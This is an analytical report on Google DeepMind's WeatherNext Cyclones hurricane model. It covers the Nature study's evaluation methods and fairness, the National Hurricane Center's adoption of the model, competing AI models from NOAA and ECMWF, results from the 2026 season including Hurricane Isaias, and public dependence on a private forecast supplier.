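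The 2026 Nature study evaluated only the Atlantic and eastern North Pacific because the 2025 storm records for other regions were still provisional. For those regions, the archive did not yet have final classifications of which systems were tropical cyclones at each hour, so the researchers could not apply the NHC's grading rules. The US agencies' wind and position estimates were also less reliable there. For the same reasons, the researchers graded only the ensemble mean, not the probabilities.

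The authors kept these results out of the main text and let the editor decide whether the abstract should refer to 2023–2024 or 2023–2025. Google DeepMind's announcement gives 2023 to 2024 as the test period, but it also includes a graph of three-day errors that runs to 2025 and cites the forecast of Hurricane Melissa as evidence of real-world impact. Someone skimming the announcement could easily conclude that the extra day was measured during the 2025 season.

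During the review, several referees wanted more of the code. The authors proposed to release the full version only on publication, arguing in part that the model had already proved reliable in real time during the 2025 season and had influenced NHC forecasts.

For 2025 the team graded three versions of the system, all with the same neural network:

- the original tracker, applied to the whole season;
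- the new tracker, also applied to the whole season;
- the forecasts as they ran live, with the original tracker until 25 September and the new one afterwards.

The two trackers produced similar storm tracks, so the gains from the new one came in intensity and, above all, in storm size.

Forecasters saw only the live version during the season. It is also the only version free of hindsight, because Google had watched the original tracker for more than three months before replacing it. Hindsight probably explains little of the improvement, since the original tracker's averaging was an identifiable flaw. The live scores are the better measure of how well the system did in 2025, while the new tracker's scores are the better guide to how well it might do in a later season.

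### How fair the comparisons were

Unlike the NHC, Alet and colleagues tested whether their model's lead could be due to chance. They drew a random sample of the test's storms 1,000 times, in which some storms could appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculated the difference between two models each time. A lead that came entirely from one long-lived hurricane would disappear whenever a sample left that hurricane out, as a little over a third would.

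Errors within a storm are related, so drawing whole storms is much stricter than drawing single forecasts. But the method still treats storms as independent. If a weather pattern pushes many of a season's forecasts off in the same direction, as happened to the NHC's five-day Atlantic forecasts in 2025, two seasons of storms contain less information than the test assumes.

Some of the team's choices favoured competing models. Forecasters usually have only a 12-hour-old ENS run to work with, but the team graded ENS as if a six-hour-old run had been available, so the model's lead over ENS could be several hours longer in live use. ECMWF also doubled the resolution of ENS in June 2023, and nearly all the Atlantic and eastern Pacific test forecasts came after that upgrade. For GenCast, Google's older AI model, the team estimated winds from the storm's central pressure, which corrected much of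 GenCast's tendency to make storms too weak. One referee questioned this adjustment, so the team published GenCast's scores with and without it.

The same referee objected that it was unfair to compare an ensemble mean with a single forecast from a model such as HAFS, and asked for scores for individual members of the Google ensemble. The authors replied that their supplement showed both. The published supplement contains a written defense of the comparison, but none of its figures shows scores for individual members. The authors later told another referee that the lack of averaging was one reason for HAFS's larger track errors.

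GenCast was the only other AI model in these comparisons. They left out ECMWF's AI model, whose track forecasts in 2025 beat the official forecast and, as Local 10 reported, ECMWF's own physics model. WeatherNext Cyclones' lead over ENS in the study therefore doesn't show how far it was ahead of the best AI model from another developer. The omission matters less for intensity, which ECMWF's AI model predicted poorly.

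### Storms that a model missed

The team graded a forecast only if every model in the comparison still predicted a cyclone at that hour. One referee warned that this rule favours "cautious" models, which miss many storms but do very well on the few they forecast.

The problem can affect WeatherNext Cyclones. If 40 of its 50 forecasts wrongly predict that a storm will die out, the remaining 10 are too few for an ensemble mean, which requires at least 30% of the forecasts. The comparison then leaves that case out instead of counting it as a bad forecast.

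The rule also makes the sample depend on which other models are in the comparison. In the comparison with regional models, the number of graded forecasts fell from 390 at three days to 292 at four. In the comparison with global models, it fell from 390 to 148, probably because one global model did not forecast four days ahead in every cycle.

The referee asked for each model's hit rate, the share of real storms that it predicted. The authors declined and pointed to another test that does penalise misses. It grades the probability that a storm, or winds of a given strength, will reach each place, and includes every storm in the archive whether or not a model predicted it. The score is called relative economic value:

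value = (cost without a forecast − cost with the forecast) / (cost without a forecast − cost with a perfect forecast)

Suppose that protecting a town costs 1 unit, an unprotected strike costs 10, and 5 of 100 threats become strikes. Without a forecast, the cheapest policy is never to protect, which costs 50. A perfect forecast would reduce that to 5, saving 45. A model that warns nine times and catches four of the five strikes costs 9 for protection and 10 for the miss, or 19 in all. It saves 31 of the possible 45, so its value is 0.69. A cautious model that warns only twice costs 2 for protection and 30 for the three misses, or 32 in all. Its value is only 0.40, even though it gives no false alarms.

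On this measure, WeatherNext Cyclones did substantially better than ENS at many lead times. Larger ensembles helped when protection cost very little compared with the possible loss. When it cost a thousandth of the loss, an ensemble of 1,000 forecasts seven days ahead was worth more than an ensemble of 50 five days ahead.

This answers the referee's objection for ENS and GenCast but not for HAFS, which the test did not include. The authors said that HAFS does not run for every storm, so a hit rate would unfairly count the missing runs as misses. They could have avoided this by counting only the storms for which HAFS ran.

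The study does not separately test how well the model predicts the formation of new cyclones. When a referee asked for such a test, the authors replied that the probability test covers formation indirectly and that the recorded time and place of formation are especially uncertain. They added that some NHC forecasters had asked them not to base future versions on the forecasters' live judgements of whether a cyclone exists, because those forecasters wanted the model's output to be independent of their judgements.

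### Authors and independent checks

Of the study's 32 authors, 23 did the work at Google. Four are from the NHC: Hogsett, Cangialosi, Martinez and David Zelinsky, who wrote one of the Humberto discussions that relied on the model. Franklin, DeMaria and Musgrave are from CIRA, where Martinez also works. The other two are from the UK Met Office.

Those names include most of the people who published scores for the model in 2025. Cangialosi and Martinez led the NHC's verification report, Franklin produced the best-known preliminary scores, and DeMaria graded the forecasts of rapid intensification. The National Weather Service also says the NHC "partnered directly" with Google DeepMind to develop the model. The NHC's report is therefore not the work of an outside body, though this does not make the scores wrong. The report's other two authors, Reinhart and Papin, did not take part in the study.

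One of the referees had separately evaluated the model's live forecasts and found that they gave better probabilities for intensity and rapid intensification than existing models did. The referee is anonymous and gave no figures, so nobody else can check the result.

The NHC's report shows that the live forecasts did well in two oceans, in a season that no model could have been trained on. It doesn't confirm the study's main result, because it covers a different year and compares the model with a different set of forecasts. It includes ECMWF's single forecast instead of the ensemble mean, and it has no scores for the model's probabilities or its forecasts of storm size.

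The report's tables allow a rough repeat of the decade-of-progress comparison. The 2025 figures below are interpolated between the lead times that Cangialosi and colleagues published. These figures are based on forecasts adjusted to the current storm, whereas the study's calculation used unadjusted ones.

| WeatherNext Cyclones' lead | Study, 2023–24 | Atlantic, 2025 | Eastern North Pacific, 2025 |
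|---|---|---|---|
| Track, at an error of 300 km | 27 h over ECMWF's ensemble | 2 h over ECMWF's single forecast | Neither error reached 300 km within five days |
| Intensity, at an error of 15 kt | 40 h over HWRF | 45 h over HWRF | 7 h over HWRF |

The Atlantic intensity result is close to the study's. The Pacific result is much smaller, and HWRF was more accurate there at five days. For Atlantic track, the model's advantage in 2025 ran out right at the 300 km level, though at three days it was still about 23 hours ahead of the ECMWF forecast. The study's averages therefore seem a reasonable guide to the size of the gain, but a poor one to the results for one ocean in one season.

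The evidence on rapid intensification is harder to reconcile. Alet and colleagues scored only the first 24 hours of each forecast, as the NHC does. For storms in 2023 and 2024, they found that the model often gave fewer false alarms than the leading operational models while catching the same share of episodes. In DeMaria's scores for 2025, the ensemble did poorly at short range and best two to three days ahead. The two analyses used different measures, and the live forecasts relied on the weaker tracker for much of the season, but neither clearly explains the difference.

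Google DeepMind has released the model, so outside researchers can now run it. They would need to choose their storms carefully, because the version that ran in 2025 was trained on data through 2024, which includes the study's own test storms. For those storms, the archived predictions on Weather Lab are a better source.

In its second live season, the model has again forecast storm tracks more accurately than the official forecast and all other publicly available guidance, according to Franklin's preliminary figures up to 6 September 2026, which Local 10 published. The figures cover the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific.

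## What agencies said and did about adoption

The NHC treated 2025 as a trial season for AI models, and in 2026 it added WeatherNext Cyclones to three of its consensus forecasts. NOAA and ECMWF were meanwhile developing their own AI models, but none has yet matched Google's record in live forecasts of both track and intensity.

### From trial to routine use at the NHC

Hogsett, then the NHC's science and operations officer, told the National Weather Service that staff had spent 2024 and 2025 learning how the new tools behaved and building trust in them. Hogsett said the staff were now ready to start adding AI models to the forecasters' "toolbox".

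Hogsett said emphatically that AI would not eventually replace human forecasters. He argued that experts are becoming more necessary as the number of models grows rapidly, because someone has to know each model's weaknesses and turn conflicting output into a single message about risk. The 2025 scores support him better on intensity than on track, because forecasters would have had smaller track errors at most lead times if they had copied the Google model.

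In their March 2026 report, Cangialosi and colleagues wrote that they expected AI models to become more reliable and more influential in the coming years. They also said that the NHC would review the membership of its consensus forecasts before the season. The National Hurricane Center's model list of 1 June 2026 has the results:

| Consensus | Forecasts | Models listed | Includes GDMI? |
|---|---|---|---|
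| TVCN (TVCA in the Atlantic) | Track | 6 | Yes |
| IVCN | Intensity | 8 | Yes |
| RVCN | Storm size | 7 | Yes |
| HCCA | Track and intensity | 11 | No |
| NNIC | Intensity | 4 | No |

Equal weights limit how far one model can move a consensus forecast. If GDMI puts a storm 60 n mi east of the average of the other five track models, including it moves the consensus only 10 n mi east. This protects forecasters from GDMI's errors, but they also lose most of the benefit when it alone is right.

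In April, CIRA had described work to add the model to HCCA as well. The June list leaves GDMI out, perhaps because there was only one season of live errors from which to set its weight. Rerunning the model on older storms would not give a fair measure of its errors, because it was trained on many of them.

The new membership also affects how forecasters should blend models by hand. Based on the June list, a forecaster could still average HCCA with GDMI, as Papin did for Imelda and Melissa, without counting the Google model twice. But an even blend of TVCA and GDMI would give GDMI seven-twelfths of the weight instead of half, because TVCA already includes GDMI.

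The model is now somewhere between experimental and operational. In *NOAA Updates on Science and Technology*, a presentation for emergency managers, Hogsett and Santos labelled the NHC's work in 2025 "experimental implementation" and its work from 2026 "full operational integration". But they also said the NHC would test new versions of Google's model during 2026. They wanted the forecasts to arrive earlier so that forecasters could use them in every cycle, which suggests that some runs in 2025 had come too late.

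### A thousand forecasts instead of 50

In 2026 Google increased the ensemble from 50 forecasts to as many as 1,000. The NHC's June list still describes the mean as an average of 50 forecasts, but the larger ensemble makes little difference to it. If individual forecasts scatter around their mean with a standard deviation of 60 n mi in each direction, the random error in the average is about 8 n mi in each direction with 50 forecasts and about 2 n mi with 1,000. Neither is large compared with the model's typical track error three days ahead.

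The larger ensemble is more useful for unlikely but dangerous outcomes. If the model gives a storm a 2% chance of hitting a particular city as a major hurricane, a set of 50 forecasts would contain no such hit about 36% of the time, so forecasters could miss the possibility. A set of 1,000 would contain about 20 hits. But running more forecasts won't reveal an error they all share. Local 10 reported in June that it was still unclear where the extra forecasts would help.

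The NHC could use an AI ensemble in its wind-speed probabilities, which estimate the chance of winds of 34, 50 or 64 kt at each location. Since 2006, it has calculated them from 1,000 simulated storms, made by adding random errors to the official forecast. These errors follow the pattern of official forecast errors over the previous five years, so they mostly reflect average forecast uncertainty. The uncertainty for Imelda was much greater than usual. Simulations based on an AI ensemble could spread out more for such a storm and less for one that is easier to predict.

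Google and NOAA were experimenting with this in 2026. Hogsett and Santos gave a cautious schedule for the new probability system, with internal evaluation in 2026, a public experiment in 2027 and operational use in 2028. The system will calculate winds on a 5 km grid instead of a 50 km one.

NHC staff have also written programs that turn the Google ensemble into a map of where cyclones may form. Hogsett and Santos showed a map based on 1,000 forecasts from 19 October 2025, two days before the first advisory on Melissa. It showed a high chance of a storm forming. The example is encouraging, but they selected it after the event. They noted that a later example, from 30 March 2026, had not yet been graded.

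### NOAA's own AI models

NOAA has built AI counterparts to its physics models. AI-GFS makes a single global forecast, and AI-GEFS makes an ensemble of 31 forecasts. According to Cayman Compass, AI-GFS needs about 0.3% of the traditional model's computing power to produce a 16-day forecast.

Hogsett and Santos presented both as promising for forecasting storm tracks. Their evidence for AI-GEFS came from the first 18 forecast cycles of one hurricane, Erin. The NHC planned to keep evaluating NOAA's AI models through the 2026 season.

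They offered no comparable evidence for intensity. Musgrave, of CIRA, told Cayman Compass that intensity "is not captured well in the AI models", although newer ones were improving as developers added records of past storms. The NHC lists weather analyses as the training data for NOAA's models and does not mention the IBTrACS storm records that Google used. NOAA's models therefore probably underestimate how strong storms will be, as earlier AI models did.

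Winds that look realistic can also be wrong. Cayman Compass reported that researchers at Rice University tested leading AI weather models on hundreds of cyclones from 2020 to 2025. The models predicted tracks very well, but some of their storms broke physical relationships that hold in real cyclones, and the inner cores tended to be too large, especially in strong storms. An agency that checked only the tracks would miss both problems.

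The NHC's June list includes AI models from NOAA and ECMWF as guidance, but the only AI weather model in the consensus forecasts above comes from a company.

NHC officials Hogsett and Santos said that the private sector was playing an important part in developing models, and that this suggested a growing role for public-private partnerships. They did not discuss what the NHC would do if Google stopped supplying forecasts. At the end of the 2026 season, in *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), NOAA's administrator, Neil Jacobs, attributed early warnings to the agency's forecasting skill and scientific expertise. His statement did not mention Google or AI.

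### ECMWF and the UK Met Office

ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, predicted storm tracks well in 2025 but greatly underestimated storm intensity. In August 2026, Maier-Gerber and colleagues described a correction called AIFS-TC, which they developed with researchers at the University of Cambridge. AIFS-TC leaves AIFS unchanged and uses a second system to predict the error in each intensity forecast.

One part of the correction is a set of decision trees that uses summary figures, such as the storm's predicted position and strength. The other is a neural network that uses the predicted wind, temperature and humidity around the storm. The team trained the correction on cyclones from 2016 to 2024, giving extra weight to rapid intensification, and tested it on storms from 2025.

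| Worldwide, 2025 storms | AIFS | AIFS-TC |
|---|---|---|
| Average bias in maximum wind | almost −29 kt | about −2 kt |
| Average error in maximum wind | roughly three times as large | about 11 kt |
| Average error during rapid intensification | about 70 kt | about 23 kt |

AIFS-TC's error of about 11 kt was statistically indistinguishable from that of FNV3, the Google model that ran in 2025. In the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, both models performed about as well as the NHC's official forecasts. A test on one season can miss a modest difference between the models, so they may not be equally good. AIFS-TC also had the advantage of running after the season, without a deadline.

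A referee of the *Nature* study had raised the alternative of a separate network that works from a finished weather forecast. AIFS-TC is close to that design, and its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as those of Google's model. Joint training may have other benefits, but it does not seem necessary for good intensity forecasts from a 28 km grid.

Forecasters could not rely on the correction in 2026. Maier-Gerber and colleagues had tested it on AIFS's single forecast. They still had to build a real-time version, test it on the AI ensemble and evaluate it with national weather services such as Météo-France. In September, Local 10 advised readers to stay wary of intensity forecasts from ECMWF's AI ensemble for the rest of the season.

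Google DeepMind names the UK Met Office as a partner, and two Met Office scientists, Caroline Bain and Helen Titley, co-wrote the *Nature* study. But Google DeepMind did not say whether Met Office forecasters use the model or how much weight they would give it. The NHC's forecasts also draw on the Met Office's own physics model, which is one of the six in the 2026 track consensus.

### The 2026 season

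The Atlantic produced ten named storms in 2026 and only one hurricane, Isaias. A very strong El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific, had made Atlantic conditions unfavourable. The eastern Pacific had 20 named storms, including ten hurricanes, eight of them major, according to *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (Commander, 2026). Any score that combines the two oceans therefore depends mainly on Pacific storms.

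In Franklin's preliminary figures up to 6 September, which Local 10 published, GDMI's five-day track errors were as much as 30% smaller than those of the official forecast. GDMI's advantage was greatest four and five days ahead, as it had been in the eastern Pacific in 2025. The figures also covered the central Pacific, but they don't show whether the model had improved on its weaker five-day performance in the Atlantic.

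Up to that point in the season, GDMI's intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones, and those from HCCA, a combination of models, were the most accurate. If the June list was still correct, HCCA did not include the Google model.

The model's best-known success of the year was its forecast for Hurricane Isaias, which struck near Destin, in the Florida Panhandle, on 9 October with winds of 105 mph (about 90 kt). Physics models at first pointed farther west, towards Louisiana or Mississippi. GDMI indicated the western Panhandle from the start, according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026).

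The most detailed comparison of the forecasts for Isaias comes from HurriLab, a weather technology company. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reported the results a week after landfall. HurriLab graded the ensembles with the fair energy score, which works like the CRPS but uses distances on a map and removes the advantage of larger ensembles.

Google's models scored best at every lead time, followed by the AI ensembles from ECMWF and NOAA. The physics ensembles from the same two agencies did much worse, with track errors more than twice the five-year average. They also predicted landfall at least 24 hours too late, while Google's forecasts from three days ahead were within a few hours of the correct time. A one-day error in landfall time can leave people on the road when the storm arrives.

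HurriLab's founder, Hogsett, left the NHC and launched the company in June. He had led the NHC's adoption of AI models and co-authored the Google study, so this assessment is not independent, and it covers only one storm. But the preliminary season totals support the same conclusion, and Lowry reported in mid-October that GDMI was still more accurate than the official track forecast across both oceans.

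The official forecast moved gradually towards the AI models, much as it had for Imelda. At 11 am on 7 October, two days before landfall, the NHC shifted its track east but kept it west of both GDMI and HCCA, according to EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026). This delay mattered more than the one for Imelda because Isaias was heading for land and the NHC issues hurricane watches about two days ahead.

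The NHC's director, Michael Brennan, told Meszaros that forecasters use a blend of the best models because every storm presents different challenges. He said human forecasters also provide continuity when models change sharply from one run to the next. He thinks the Google model still needs some work, because its intensity forecasts for Isaias were less accurate than the NHC's own. His staff regularly send Google feedback.

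All these scores for 2026 are preliminary until the NHC completes its review of the season.

### Who depends on whom

Google decides which version of its model to run. It replaced the tracker during the 2025 season and introduced an updated model, WeatherNext 2, that October. By September 2026 it was showing forecasts from an experimental WeatherNext 3 on Weather Lab. Lowry told Meszaros that developers can update AI models in months or even weeks, but update physics models once a year at most.

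Fast updates bring improvements sooner, but they also make forecasters' experience with a model outdated. A forecaster who has learned that a model tends to make weak storms too strong may correct for an error that the new version no longer makes. A formula such as HCCA has the same problem if its weights are based on an older version's errors. NOAA's agreement with Google provides for routine evaluation of new versions, which reduces this risk if it happens before forecasters start using them.

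Google could also stop supplying forecasts. NOAA did not say in its announcement how long the agreement would last. The NHC could still issue forecasts without GDMI, since TVCN and IVCN need only two of their listed members to run. But it would lose its most accurate track model, and forecasters would have to rely on guidance that did much worse for Isaias.

The NHC has long depended on models it does not control, including those from ECMWF, the UK Met Office and the Canadian weather service. In its list of models, the NHC notes that agreements with the suppliers restrict public access to the ECMWF and Met Office models, but it includes no such note for Google's. Those three suppliers are public bodies whose purpose is to forecast the weather, whereas a company may have good reasons to support hurricane forecasting today but different priorities in five years.

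WeatherNext Cyclones depends on public institutions for the weather and storm records used to train it and for the starting data of every live forecast. Andersson, of Google DeepMind, told Fortune (2025) that progress in hurricane forecasting was due to the "radical and revolutionary technical openness" of meteorology.

Google already has the historical data, so restricting access later would not undo its model's training. The live data is harder to replace. If ECMWF stopped running its physics model because AI forecasts were better, Google's model would lose the data it starts each forecast from. AI models are cheap to run, but their forecasts still depend on governments paying for satellites, aircraft, observing stations and the physics model that combines the measurements.

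### What the open release changes

On 6 August 2026 Google DeepMind released the code and trained parameters of WeatherNext Cyclones and WeatherNext 2, along with a smaller version that runs on a single chip in a free online notebook. The company said anyone could build on them, including for operational forecasting. If Google withdrew its service, the NHC or another agency could run its own copy of the models.

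The computing is manageable for a small ensemble. A 15-day forecast takes up to a minute on one of Google's AI chips, but the NHC needs only the first five and a quarter days, or 21 of the 60 steps. If the time is proportional to the number of steps, one chip could produce 50 such forecasts in about 18 minutes, within the 50 minutes between the delivery of the ECMWF analysis and the NHC's deadline. A set of 1,000 would take one chip almost six hours, so an agency would need at least seven chips to finish in time, and more to allow time to extract and send the storm tracks.

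The release does not supply the starting data, so an agency would need to get ECMWF analyses promptly on its own. It could start from the GFS analysis instead, but the forecasts would probably be less accurate because the last stage of the network's training used ECMWF analyses.

Keeping the model up to date is harder. The released parameters are fixed, but ECMWF's analyses will change as the centre improves its physics model and gains new observations. To retrain the full system, an agency would need staff with the right expertise and would have to process nearly 20 terabytes of data and retrain four networks. The August release also did not include WeatherNext 3, so an agency that relied on the public copy could fall behind Google's own service.

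An agency could instead leave the released network unchanged and train a small correction for its errors, as ECMWF did with AIFS. That would need much less computing, but it could correct only errors that follow a pattern in past forecasts. If the network predicted a track towards the wrong coast for a reason not seen in those forecasts, the correction would probably not fix it.
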